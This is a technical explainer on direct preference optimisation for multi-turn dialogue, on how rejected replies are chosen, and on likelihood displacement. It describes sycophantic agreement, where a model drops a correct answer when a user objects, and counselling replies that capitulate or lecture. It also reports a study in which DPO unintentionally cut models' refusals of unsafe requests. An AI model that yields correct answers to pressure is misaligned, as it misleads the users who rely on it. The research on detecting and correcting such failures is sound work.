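# Direct preference optimisation in multi-turn conversation and the choice of rejected responses

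## What direct preference optimisation is, and what it is asked to fix in conversation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one labelled as better (the chosen reply) and the other as worse (the rejected reply). Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, where a model answers only one message. Developers now also use DPO on conversations of several turns, where a model can fail in ways that a single exchange doesn't expose, such as giving up a correct answer because the user objected to it.

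### The model as a policy, and the order of training

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole reply gives the probability of that reply. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

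where x is the prompt, y is a reply of T tokens, and y_t is its token at position t. The symbol π stands for a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are replies, and "the policy" means the language model in training. Any particular reply of fifty words has a minute probability, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

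Developers usually train a usable policy in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that follows a quiz question with more quiz questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example replies. Next, preference training, of which DPO is one form, trains it on comparisons between better and worse replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is updated using a score for each attempt. The score often comes from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests.

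The stages differ a good deal in size. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained with SFT on about 2.9 million examples, DPO on 150,000 pairs, and finally reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of a modern recipe, but recipes vary. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) present Japanese models whose post-training consists of SFT and DPO. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds a round of SFT after reinforcement learning to close gaps found in evaluation. *Rufus-Air* (2026) leaves out DPO in favour of reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, so that the model learns from its own fresh output instead of a fixed set of pairs.

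The purpose of the preference stage has also widened. It began as a way to align models with human tastes and values. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, treats it as a way to improve capability further when imitating good replies no longer helps.

### The loss

DPO is easiest to understand from the procedure it replaced. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model gives each reply a score r(x, y). Developers fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a chosen reply y_w (w for winning) and a rejected reply y_l (l for losing), the reward model's loss is

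$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This requires running several networks and sampling from the policy throughout training, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, for a given reward function and a given strength of penalty, the best policy has a known formula, and that turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy itself. They put that expression into the reward model's loss, and the separate reward model dropped out. What remains is the DPO loss. Each pair first gets a margin, m:

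$$m=\beta\Big[\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)-\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The loss then averages a simple function of that margin over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- x is the context, y_w the chosen reply and y_l the rejected reply. Together they form one preference pair.
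- 𝒟 is the dataset of such pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- π_θ is the policy, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the SFT model.
- β (beta) is a positive number that the developer sets.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural ones.

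Each inner bracket in the margin is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference model's. Multiplying it by beta gives the reply's implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which is positive if the reply has become more probable since DPO began and negative if it has become less probable. The margin is therefore the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on this margin and falls as it grows.

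At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that beta is 0.1, and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 2 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 3. The chosen reply is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected reply about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss on this pair is about 0.47.

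A long or unusual reply has a low probability under any model, so comparing raw probabilities would put it at a disadvantage. DPO therefore divides each reply's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model. The comparison then reflects only changes made during DPO.

Beta controls how closely the policy stays tied to the reference model, and a larger beta means a tighter tie. This is because beta multiplies the change in log-probability. To reach a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must differ by 40 when beta is 0.05, but only by 4 when beta is 0.5. With a large beta, a small change in the policy is therefore enough to satisfy the loss, and further training has little effect. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, that a policy with a small beta can move far from the reference and over-optimise, meaning that it keeps improving on the training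 objective after its replies have stopped getting better. Instella-MoE's recipe sets beta to 5.0, while *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026), a study of language models as counsellors, uses 0.5. These settings are not directly comparable, because the distance a model moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the learning rate in Chen and colleagues' runs is 125 times that of Instella-MoE.

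The formula has no term for why a reply is bad or how bad it is, and no list of faults to avoid. The model can learn about the fault only from how the text of the rejected reply differs from that of the chosen one.

### On-policy and off-policy replies

A reply is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from any other source, such as a person, another model, or a script. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes both replies and people then label them, so both replies start out on-policy. But ordinary DPO fixes the dataset before training starts, so even these replies become less on-policy as training moves the model away from the version that wrote them.

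Both replies in each of Instella-MoE's pairs are off-policy, meaning that they come from models other than the one being tuned. The chosen replies come from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model in the same family with about a fiftieth as many. Models that supply training replies are called teacher models, even when they supply only the bad examples. Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one, without judging each pair, is called delta learning. Its premise is that the gap in quality between the two replies matters more than the quality of either. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* contrasts this with earlier advice, from around 2024, that some of the replies should come from the model being tuned, so that training acts on text the model produces.

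Chen and colleagues collected rejected replies in two ways. They created scripted, off-policy failures by asking a strong model to play a flawed counsellor, and they also sampled replies from the model they were about to train and kept the bad ones. A scripted failure can show a fault clearly even if the model being trained would hardly ever write it.

### What goes wrong over several turns

The formula is the same for conversations as for single questions. The context x becomes the whole conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the pair holds two candidate replies to it. Researchers have several ways of cutting a conversation into such pairs. A conversation allows more kinds of fault, because a reply can be wrong in light of something said many turns earlier.

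Instructions that the user later changes are a clear case. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) describe a user who asks for a bulleted summary, later sets a limit of a hundred words, and later still cancels the bullets, before asking about something else and then coming back. The word limit should still apply, but the bullets should be gone. A model can fail by forgetting an instruction that is still in force, which they call persistence failure, or by following one that the user has withdrawn, which they call relapse. They built 947 preference pairs from the model's own replies. In 663 the rejected reply follows a withdrawn instruction, and in the other 284 it breaks one still in force. Although a program can check for both failures, someone still had to decide which to reject and how often. A dataset's rejected class is the kind of reply it uses as the rejected one in its pairs.

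Other failures concern how a model behaves when a person pushes back, and no simple program can detect them. Chen and colleagues take two such failures from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are in two minds about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. These clients often argue for staying as they are. A good counsellor "rolls with" the resistance, which means reflecting what the client has said and respecting that the decision is the client's, while keeping the possibility of change in the conversation. In capitulation, the counsellor drops the goal to keep the client comfortable, either by agreeing that no change is needed or by retreating into small talk. Confrontation is the opposite failure, in which the counsellor pursues the goal by arguing, warning, moralising or giving orders, and disregards the client's own view.

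To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 3 on two scales. Goal persistence measures how well the reply keeps the session focused on the change the client came to discuss. Relational attunement measures how well it responds to the client's stated position and respects their autonomy. A score of 2 or more counts as high. Capitulation is low persistence with high attunement, and confrontation is the reverse. A good reply scores high on both scales, and a reply that scores low on both counts as collapse.

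Sycophantic agreement is a factual failure that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) define over two turns in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model first answers a factual question correctly, the user objects (one of their prompts is "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake"), and the model switches to a wrong answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a slightly different test, in which the model echoes a user's false claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. It also separates this behaviour from genuine agreement, where the user is right, and from sycophantic praise, which flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. This report uses Blank and colleagues' definition because it requires the model to have had the right answer and abandoned it.

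Capitulation differs from sycophantic agreement, although the model yields to pressure in both. A counsellor who capitulates gives up a purpose, often without saying anything false, whereas in sycophantic agreement the model abandons a correct answer. Chen and colleagues decline to claim that the failures they describe reduce to sycophancy or generalise it. Experiments would be needed to show whether training against one affects the other.

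### One conversation and two possible rejections

In an invented example, a woman is talking to a counselling assistant about drinking less. A few turns in, she says that she only drinks with colleagues after work and that everyone there does the same. A good reply, which will serve as the chosen reply, might be, "Those evenings sound like a big part of belonging there. If you did drink less, what would you want to keep?"

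A reply that gives in to the user might read, "Honestly, that sounds normal. If everyone does it, there's probably nothing here you need to change." A reply that lectures might read, "Everyone doing it doesn't make it safe. You need to set a two-drink limit this week and stick to it." Both are worse than the chosen reply, so either could be the rejected response in a valid preference pair. Does it matter which one the dataset rejects?

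One can reasonably argue that the choice of rejected reply matters little. The two pairs share the same context and chosen reply, and any competent judge would prefer that reply in both. If training simply draws the model towards the chosen reply, changing the rejected one should have little effect.

One argument that the choice of rejected replies matters is that the loss depends only on the contrast between the chosen and rejected replies. Chen and colleagues publish a pair in which the rejected reply lectures. Both replies get full marks for goal persistence and differ only in attunement, 3 against 0. In another published pair, the rejected reply caves in, and the scores differ in persistence, 2 against 0, with full marks for attunement on both sides. A dataset in which every rejected reply lectures therefore has no example of a reply that is bad because it dropped the subject. A model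 trained on it could learn to avoid lecturing by becoming gentler, as intended, or by bringing up drinking less often. If every rejected reply caves in, the model could instead learn to stay on the subject by pushing.

The model's existing tendencies may matter too. Models differ in their failure profile, meaning how often each kind of failure appears in their replies before this training begins. If a model often lectures and seldom caves in, the rejected reply that lectures is far more typical of its own output than the one that caves in.

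## What the mathematics says about the rejected side

The choice of which kind of response to reject affects the model only through the text of the pairs. The gradient describes how one pair changes the model, and the optimum describes the model that a whole dataset would produce if training ran to convergence. Neither fully determines what happens to replies that appear in the data as neither chosen nor rejected, so training against one failure can produce more of another.

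### One step of training

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that quantity fastest. Training moves the weights a little way against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin, and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the gradient of the margin, which leaves

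$$\nabla m=\beta\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two and averaging over the dataset gives the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong ordering of the pair under the implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.12 if the margin reaches 2, and rises to about 0.88 if the margin reaches −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

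The weight depends on how far the two probabilities have moved since training began, not on how often the model writes the rejected reply. Suppose scripted failures of some kind make up one in a billion of the model's replies, and training makes each of them ten billion times less likely. With beta at 0.1, this alone raises the margin by 2.3 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to about 0.10. But it frees at most a billionth of the model's probability for other replies, so a user would see no difference. Chen and colleagues' scripted failures likewise widened the margin but left the model's replies unchanged.

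Rejected replies sampled from the model itself work differently. If they are a plain random sample, they contribute nothing on average to the first step, because the average of ∇log π over a model's own replies is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Only the push towards the chosen replies remains, which is the same push that SFT applies. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a whole training run. It shows that when the chosen replies stay fixed, the rejected ones are always freshly sampled from the current policy, and beta is small, DPO is close to SFT on the chosen replies plus a pull towards the reference model.

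Developers who build a rejected class keep only the samples that show a certain fault, rather than a plain random sample. If C is the set of replies with that fault, the same algebra gives an average gradient of ∇log π(C), where π(C) is the total probability of the class. The rejected side then lowers that class's share of the model's output.

### The policy that a dataset points to

Suppose that, for one context x, the chosen replies come from a distribution p_w and the rejected replies come independently from a distribution p_l. For any two replies a and b, the dataset contains pairs where a is chosen over b in proportion to p_w(a) p_l(b), and pairs where b is chosen over a in proportion to p_w(b) p_l(a). The odds that a wins are the first product divided by the second.

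DPO's loss is the standard one for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it is lowest when the model's odds match the odds in the data. The model's log-odds that a beats b are the implicit reward of a minus that of b. These match the data for every pair of replies at once if

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

Solving for the policy gives

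$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Pan and colleagues prove this result without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, had already derived the same expression, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a version for two replies at a time. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected replies are independent given the context. This fails when each rejected reply is an edited version of the chosen one. The derivation also assumes that the model can fit any distribution and that training reaches the optimum.

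Features equally common in chosen and rejected replies therefore cancel out. If four in five chosen replies open by reflecting the client's words, and so do four in five rejected replies whatever their other qualities, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1, and training does not push the model to use that opening more or less often.

A beta below 1 amplifies the differences between the chosen and rejected replies. At the optimum, a kind of reply that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 4 when beta is 0.5, and a factor of 1,024 when beta is 0.1. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so these factors indicate the direction of the change better than its size. The ratio does seem to matter in practice. Blank and colleagues found that the log of the ratio between two teacher models' rates of sycophantic agreement predicts the rate in the model trained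 on their replies.

Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_w)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_l)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. DPO therefore moves the policy towards the chosen distribution, away from the rejected one, and back towards the reference model it started from. When beta is 1 and the rejected replies come from the reference model, the last two terms cancel and the optimum is p_w.

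### The ideal rejected distribution

The formula also works in reverse. If a developer knows which policy they want, which replies should they reject? Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, answer this for the case in which the chosen replies come from the reference model, which is roughly true when SFT has already trained that model on them. Setting p_w equal to π_ref and solving for p_l gives

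$$p_l(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\,\beta}}$$

where π* is now the target policy. The ideal rejected replies are typical of the reference model, with extra weight on whatever it produces more often than the target would.

Suppose a model's replies are 60% good, 30% lecturing and 10% caving in, and the target is 90%, 5% and 5%. With beta at 1, the ideal rejected set is about 17% good, 75% lecturing and about 8% caving in. Good replies belong in it because, in this setting, the chosen replies are also sampled from the reference model, faults included.

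Won and colleagues present this as resolving a disagreement over whether rejected replies should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly worse. They argue that developers should aim for neither a large gap nor a small one. They tested the theory on small artificial distributions with a known target, which DPO recovered more closely than four other preference losses did. The formula is harder to use with real language models because nobody can write down the target probability of every reply. Developers can still apply the general idea by measuring what the model overproduces and rejecting mainly that.

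### Replies on neither side

Pan and colleagues use the optimum to argue that the rejected side often matters little. If two rejected distributions differ only among replies that the chosen side almost never contains, the ratio p_w/p_l is close to zero for those replies in both cases, so the two datasets should lead to similar policies. Their experiments, which vary the quality of the rejected replies, are consistent with this.

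This argument does not fully cover the counselling example. The chosen replies neither lecture nor cave in, so replacing one failure with the other changes p_l only where p_w is about zero, as the argument requires. But a dataset that rejects only lectures contains no replies that cave in, on either side. For those replies the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. Under another of Pan and colleagues' theorems, a high-reward reply absent from the data keeps its probability after a training step. That could hold only if changing the probability of one reply did not affect the others, but in a neural network all replies depend on the same weights.

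The effect of training on a failure that is missing from the data therefore depends on what the model's internal representation of that failure has in common with its representations of the replies in the data.

### A worked example with two shared features

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a training run. They start from the shares Chen and colleagues measured in one model's replies to resistant clients: 52% good, 8.5% capitulating and 35% confronting. The remaining 4.5% are neither attuned nor persistent.

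A model turns scores called logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a reply's logit multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that each kind of reply z has a list of features, φ(z), and that its logit is a weighted sum of them. The rescaling term is the same for both replies in a pair and cancels, so a step of unit size on one pair changes the logit of any reply z by

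$$\Delta(z)=\varphi(z)\cdot\big(\varphi(y_w)-\varphi(y_l)\big)$$

The dot means multiplying the lists feature by feature and adding the results. A reply, whether or not it appears in the data, gains if it resembles the chosen reply in the ways that the chosen reply differs from the rejected one.

If each class has its own feature and shares none with the others, rejecting confrontation raises the logit of good replies by 1, lowers that of confronting replies by 1, and leaves the other two unchanged. Capitulation falls from 8.5% to 5.1%, because raising the logit of good replies lowers the probability of every other class.

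Suppose that replies can have two features, attunement and persistence. A good reply has both, a capitulating reply has only attunement, a confronting reply has only persistence, and the remaining replies have neither. Subtracting the confronting reply's features from the good reply's leaves only attunement, because both replies have persistence. A unit step in that direction adds 1 to the logit of every attuned reply, including capitulating ones, whose share rises to 11.3%.

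| Illustration (% of replies) | Good | Capitulating | Confronting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52.0 | 8.5 | 35.0 | 4.5 |
| Separate logits, reject confrontation | 84.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Shared features, reject confrontation | 69.3 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Shared features, reject capitulation | 56.7 | 3.4 | 38.1 | 1.8 |
| Shared features, reject an even mix | 65.0 | 6.4 | 26.5 | 2.1 |

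Rejecting capitulation has the reverse effect. The pairs favour persistence, so confrontation rises from 35% to 38.1%. When the rejected replies are an even mix of the two failures, the average step adds 1 to the score of good replies and 0.5 to the score of each failure, so both failures become rarer.

The step with separate logits is larger because it widens the gap between good and confronting replies by 2 instead of 1. If the step is halved to make the comparison fairer, capitulation still falls, to 7.1%. The increase in capitulation in this example therefore comes from the shared features. Separate logits can also increase capitulation slightly when the model starts out writing more rejected replies than good ones, because the good replies then gain less probability than the rejected ones lose. The difference is spread across all other replies in proportion to their existing probability,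 so it doesn't favour capitulation.

The two-feature model probably understates the problem. It makes a lecture exactly as persistent as a good reply, and the share of persistent replies falls only from 87.0% to 86.5%. If confronting replies had 1.5 times as much of the persistence feature, rejecting them would lower persistence as well as raise attunement. Capitulation would then reach 17.8%, and the share of persistent replies would drop to 78.7%.

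*MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models through their internal activations, describes DPO as approximately a shift along one fixed direction in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing text. This description relies on a linear approximation, and the paper notes that different preference pairs need not share a direction. A dataset whose rejected replies all have the same fault seems more likely than most to produce a shared direction.

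### Likelihood displacement

DPO doesn't guarantee that the chosen reply becomes more probable. In the worked figures for the loss, the chosen reply's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected reply's fell by 3. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen by 2 and 7, the margin and the loss would be the same. The probability lost by both replies would have to go to other replies.

By 2024 several groups had seen chosen replies become less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability goes to replies about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long replies or large datasets, so Razin and colleagues tested a single prompt with one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never"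 as a response to a statement. The largest drop in the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, was from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

The explanation follows the same rule as the two-feature example. A model stores a vector for each word it can output. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the better a word's vector lines up with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, the more log-probability the word gains. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes a good deal of it. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", so a word with the opposite meaning can line up with it better than "No" does.

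For longer replies they derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the chosen reply, and H_l the same sum for the rejected reply. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two replies more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen reply. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset, with no training. Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking by score. Chosen replies lost more probability in sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict this loss.

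They then used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both replies had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. After training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests.

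Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

This is in tension with what the optimum implies for designing rejected replies. A pair that differs in only one fault isolates that fault well, because everything else cancels. However, the model may also represent the two replies similarly, which is the condition for displacement. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs are an extreme case, since in most of them the two replies do not differ in the behaviour that the training was meant to change.

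### Where the lost probability goes

Later work made the condition for displacement more exact. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one training step on the chosen reply. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and η for the learning rate. The change in the chosen reply's probability is approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

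The chosen reply loses probability when g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², a condition with the same form as the CHES score. This can happen only if the two vectors point in similar directions and g_l is longer, meaning that the rejected reply has a stronger effect on the weights.

Their second theorem describes where lost probability goes. If the chosen reply loses probability in a step, the rejected reply doesn't gain any, and the probability goes mainly to the reply that was already most likely. If the rejected reply loses probability, it goes to the chosen reply or to that most likely reply. To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They used five correct answers as chosen replies and five wrong ones as rejected replies. The model's most likely answer was not among the preferred ones, and they left it out of the data. During DPO, the chosen answers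 gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but the most likely answer gained probability too.

This evidence comes from one calculation and one very small model, and the theorem looks too strong as a general rule. Razin and colleagues' analysis implies that a likely reply should lose probability if it resembles the rejected one. The two results are consistent if resemblance determines which replies gain in relative terms and prior probability determines how large each gain is in absolute terms. A reply that rises from 20% to 30% gains far more probability than one that rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, though both grow by half. On that reading, a failure missing from the data is most likely to grow if the model already commits it fairly often and it shares features with the chosen replies.

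Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't prevent displacement. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty applies only to replies in the dataset. If some reply outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the solutions to that problem lower the probability of every reply in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its value under the reference model. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, in effect raises beta for a reply as its probability falls.

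The implicit reward of chosen replies can fall during training without displacement. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in DPO on models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of chosen replies rose and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected replies fell to −25. At +2, the chosen replies were still more likely than before training, so their decline from a peak is a milder problem than the displacement Razin and colleagues defined.

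Researchers also disagree about what to do with similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the studies blaming such pairs measure similarity in different ways, and says the evidence suggests these pairs "might contribute more than others". It handles small-margin pairs by a separate method instead of discarding them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also objects to filtering out difficult pairs. It introduces them through a curriculum, which orders training examples by difficulty, and reports better results than two modified losses designed to stop displacement. Won and colleagues treat displacement as partly useful. In their account, it happens when preferences carry diffuse information about many qualities at once, which spreads the policy's probability more widely. They find that learning such information goes with better general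 instruction-following.

### Bounding the influence of the rejected reply

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the logarithm in the loss. Suppose that a chosen reply has a probability of 0.40 and a rejected reply 0.10. Raising the chosen reply's probability by 0.05 adds 0.12 to the difference between their log-probabilities, while lowering the rejected reply's by 0.05 adds 0.69. The same change in probability therefore reduces the loss more when it is made to the rejected reply. As the rejected reply's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum even if the chosen reply's probability falls, provided that it does not also approach zero.

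Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected reply with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Once the rejected reply is close to zero, pushing it further achieves almost nothing, and the loss can improve only if the chosen reply becomes more likely.

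Using π_mix for the rejected reply also limits how far the chosen reply's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises during training, the ratio of π_θ(y_w) to π_mix(y_l) can't fall below its starting value, π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). Since π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), π_θ(y_w) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w). With λ at 0.5, the chosen reply keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair, so it doesn't guarantee this bound for each pair in a large dataset.

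Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval, a test of whether replies follow checkable instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with an SFT term | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.25 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.73 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but by small margins, and each configuration had only one run, so chance could account for part of the difference.

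A bound of this kind limits how hard training pushes against the rejected reply, but it doesn't supply a comparison between a good reply and the failure that the dataset leaves out. In the two-feature example, a first step of Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) with confrontation as the rejected reply still raises capitulation from 8.5% to 10.0%.

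## Pairs that differ in one reply

The most common way to apply DPO to dialogue is with turn-level pairs, whose two sides share the whole history and differ in one assistant reply. As Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future*, Rafailov and colleagues already applied DPO this way to Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where only the last assistant message had two versions.

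The loss uses the log-probabilities of only the tokens in the two replies. The conversation history affects how likely each reply is, but the loss doesn't score the earlier assistant messages. A fault that the developer wants to train against therefore has to appear in the reply that differs.

*Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), a paper on assistants that switch between tasks and small talk, gives an example in which a user asks whether an expensive hotel the assistant suggested has free Wi-Fi. In both candidate replies, the assistant runs the same hotel search and answers yes. The chosen reply also offers to book a room, while the rejected one stops after the answer. Nothing in the rejected reply is false or unhelpful, so the pair can mainly teach the model to offer a next step. A model trained on many such pairs might make offers that users don't want.

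### Several pairs from one conversation

One conversation can supply several pairs. Suppose the woman who wants to drink less sends four messages and gets four replies. Cutting the conversation just before each reply gives four contexts, and each can have its own pair.

| Pair | Earlier history | Latest user message | A failure the rejected reply could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | She would like to drink less | Giving orders before asking anything |
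| 2 | Message 1 and reply 1 | She describes a typical week | Ignoring what she has just described |
| 3 | Messages and replies 1–2 | She drinks only with colleagues, who all do the same | Agreeing that nothing needs to change |
| 4 | Messages and replies 1–3 | She asks what to try first | Suggesting a plan for evenings alone at home |

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the Italian company Engineering Group, also splits a conversation with n assistant messages into n samples, one for each reply, with the full history before it. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B then write new candidates for that reply, the same pairing of a strong and a weak teacher model that Instella-MoE uses. The original assistant message is no longer a candidate, but it stays in the history of the later samples. The loss is APO, a variant of DPO.

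EngGPT2's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53 to 70 during this stage. However, Ciarfaglia and colleagues report stage-by-stage scores only for knowledge and mathematics, which don't measure how the per-turn pairs affected conversation.

The point where a developer cuts the conversation also limits which failures the rejected reply can contain. The first reply in the example can't capitulate, because the client hasn't resisted yet. The fault in the fourth pair depends on something she said one message earlier. A recipe that uses every turn will include many contexts in which neither failure can occur. When a weak model writes the rejected replies, the third pair will contain capitulation only if that model happens to capitulate.

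Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs of conversations that differ only in the final turn. One reason is that annotators need much longer to compare two whole conversations than two replies.

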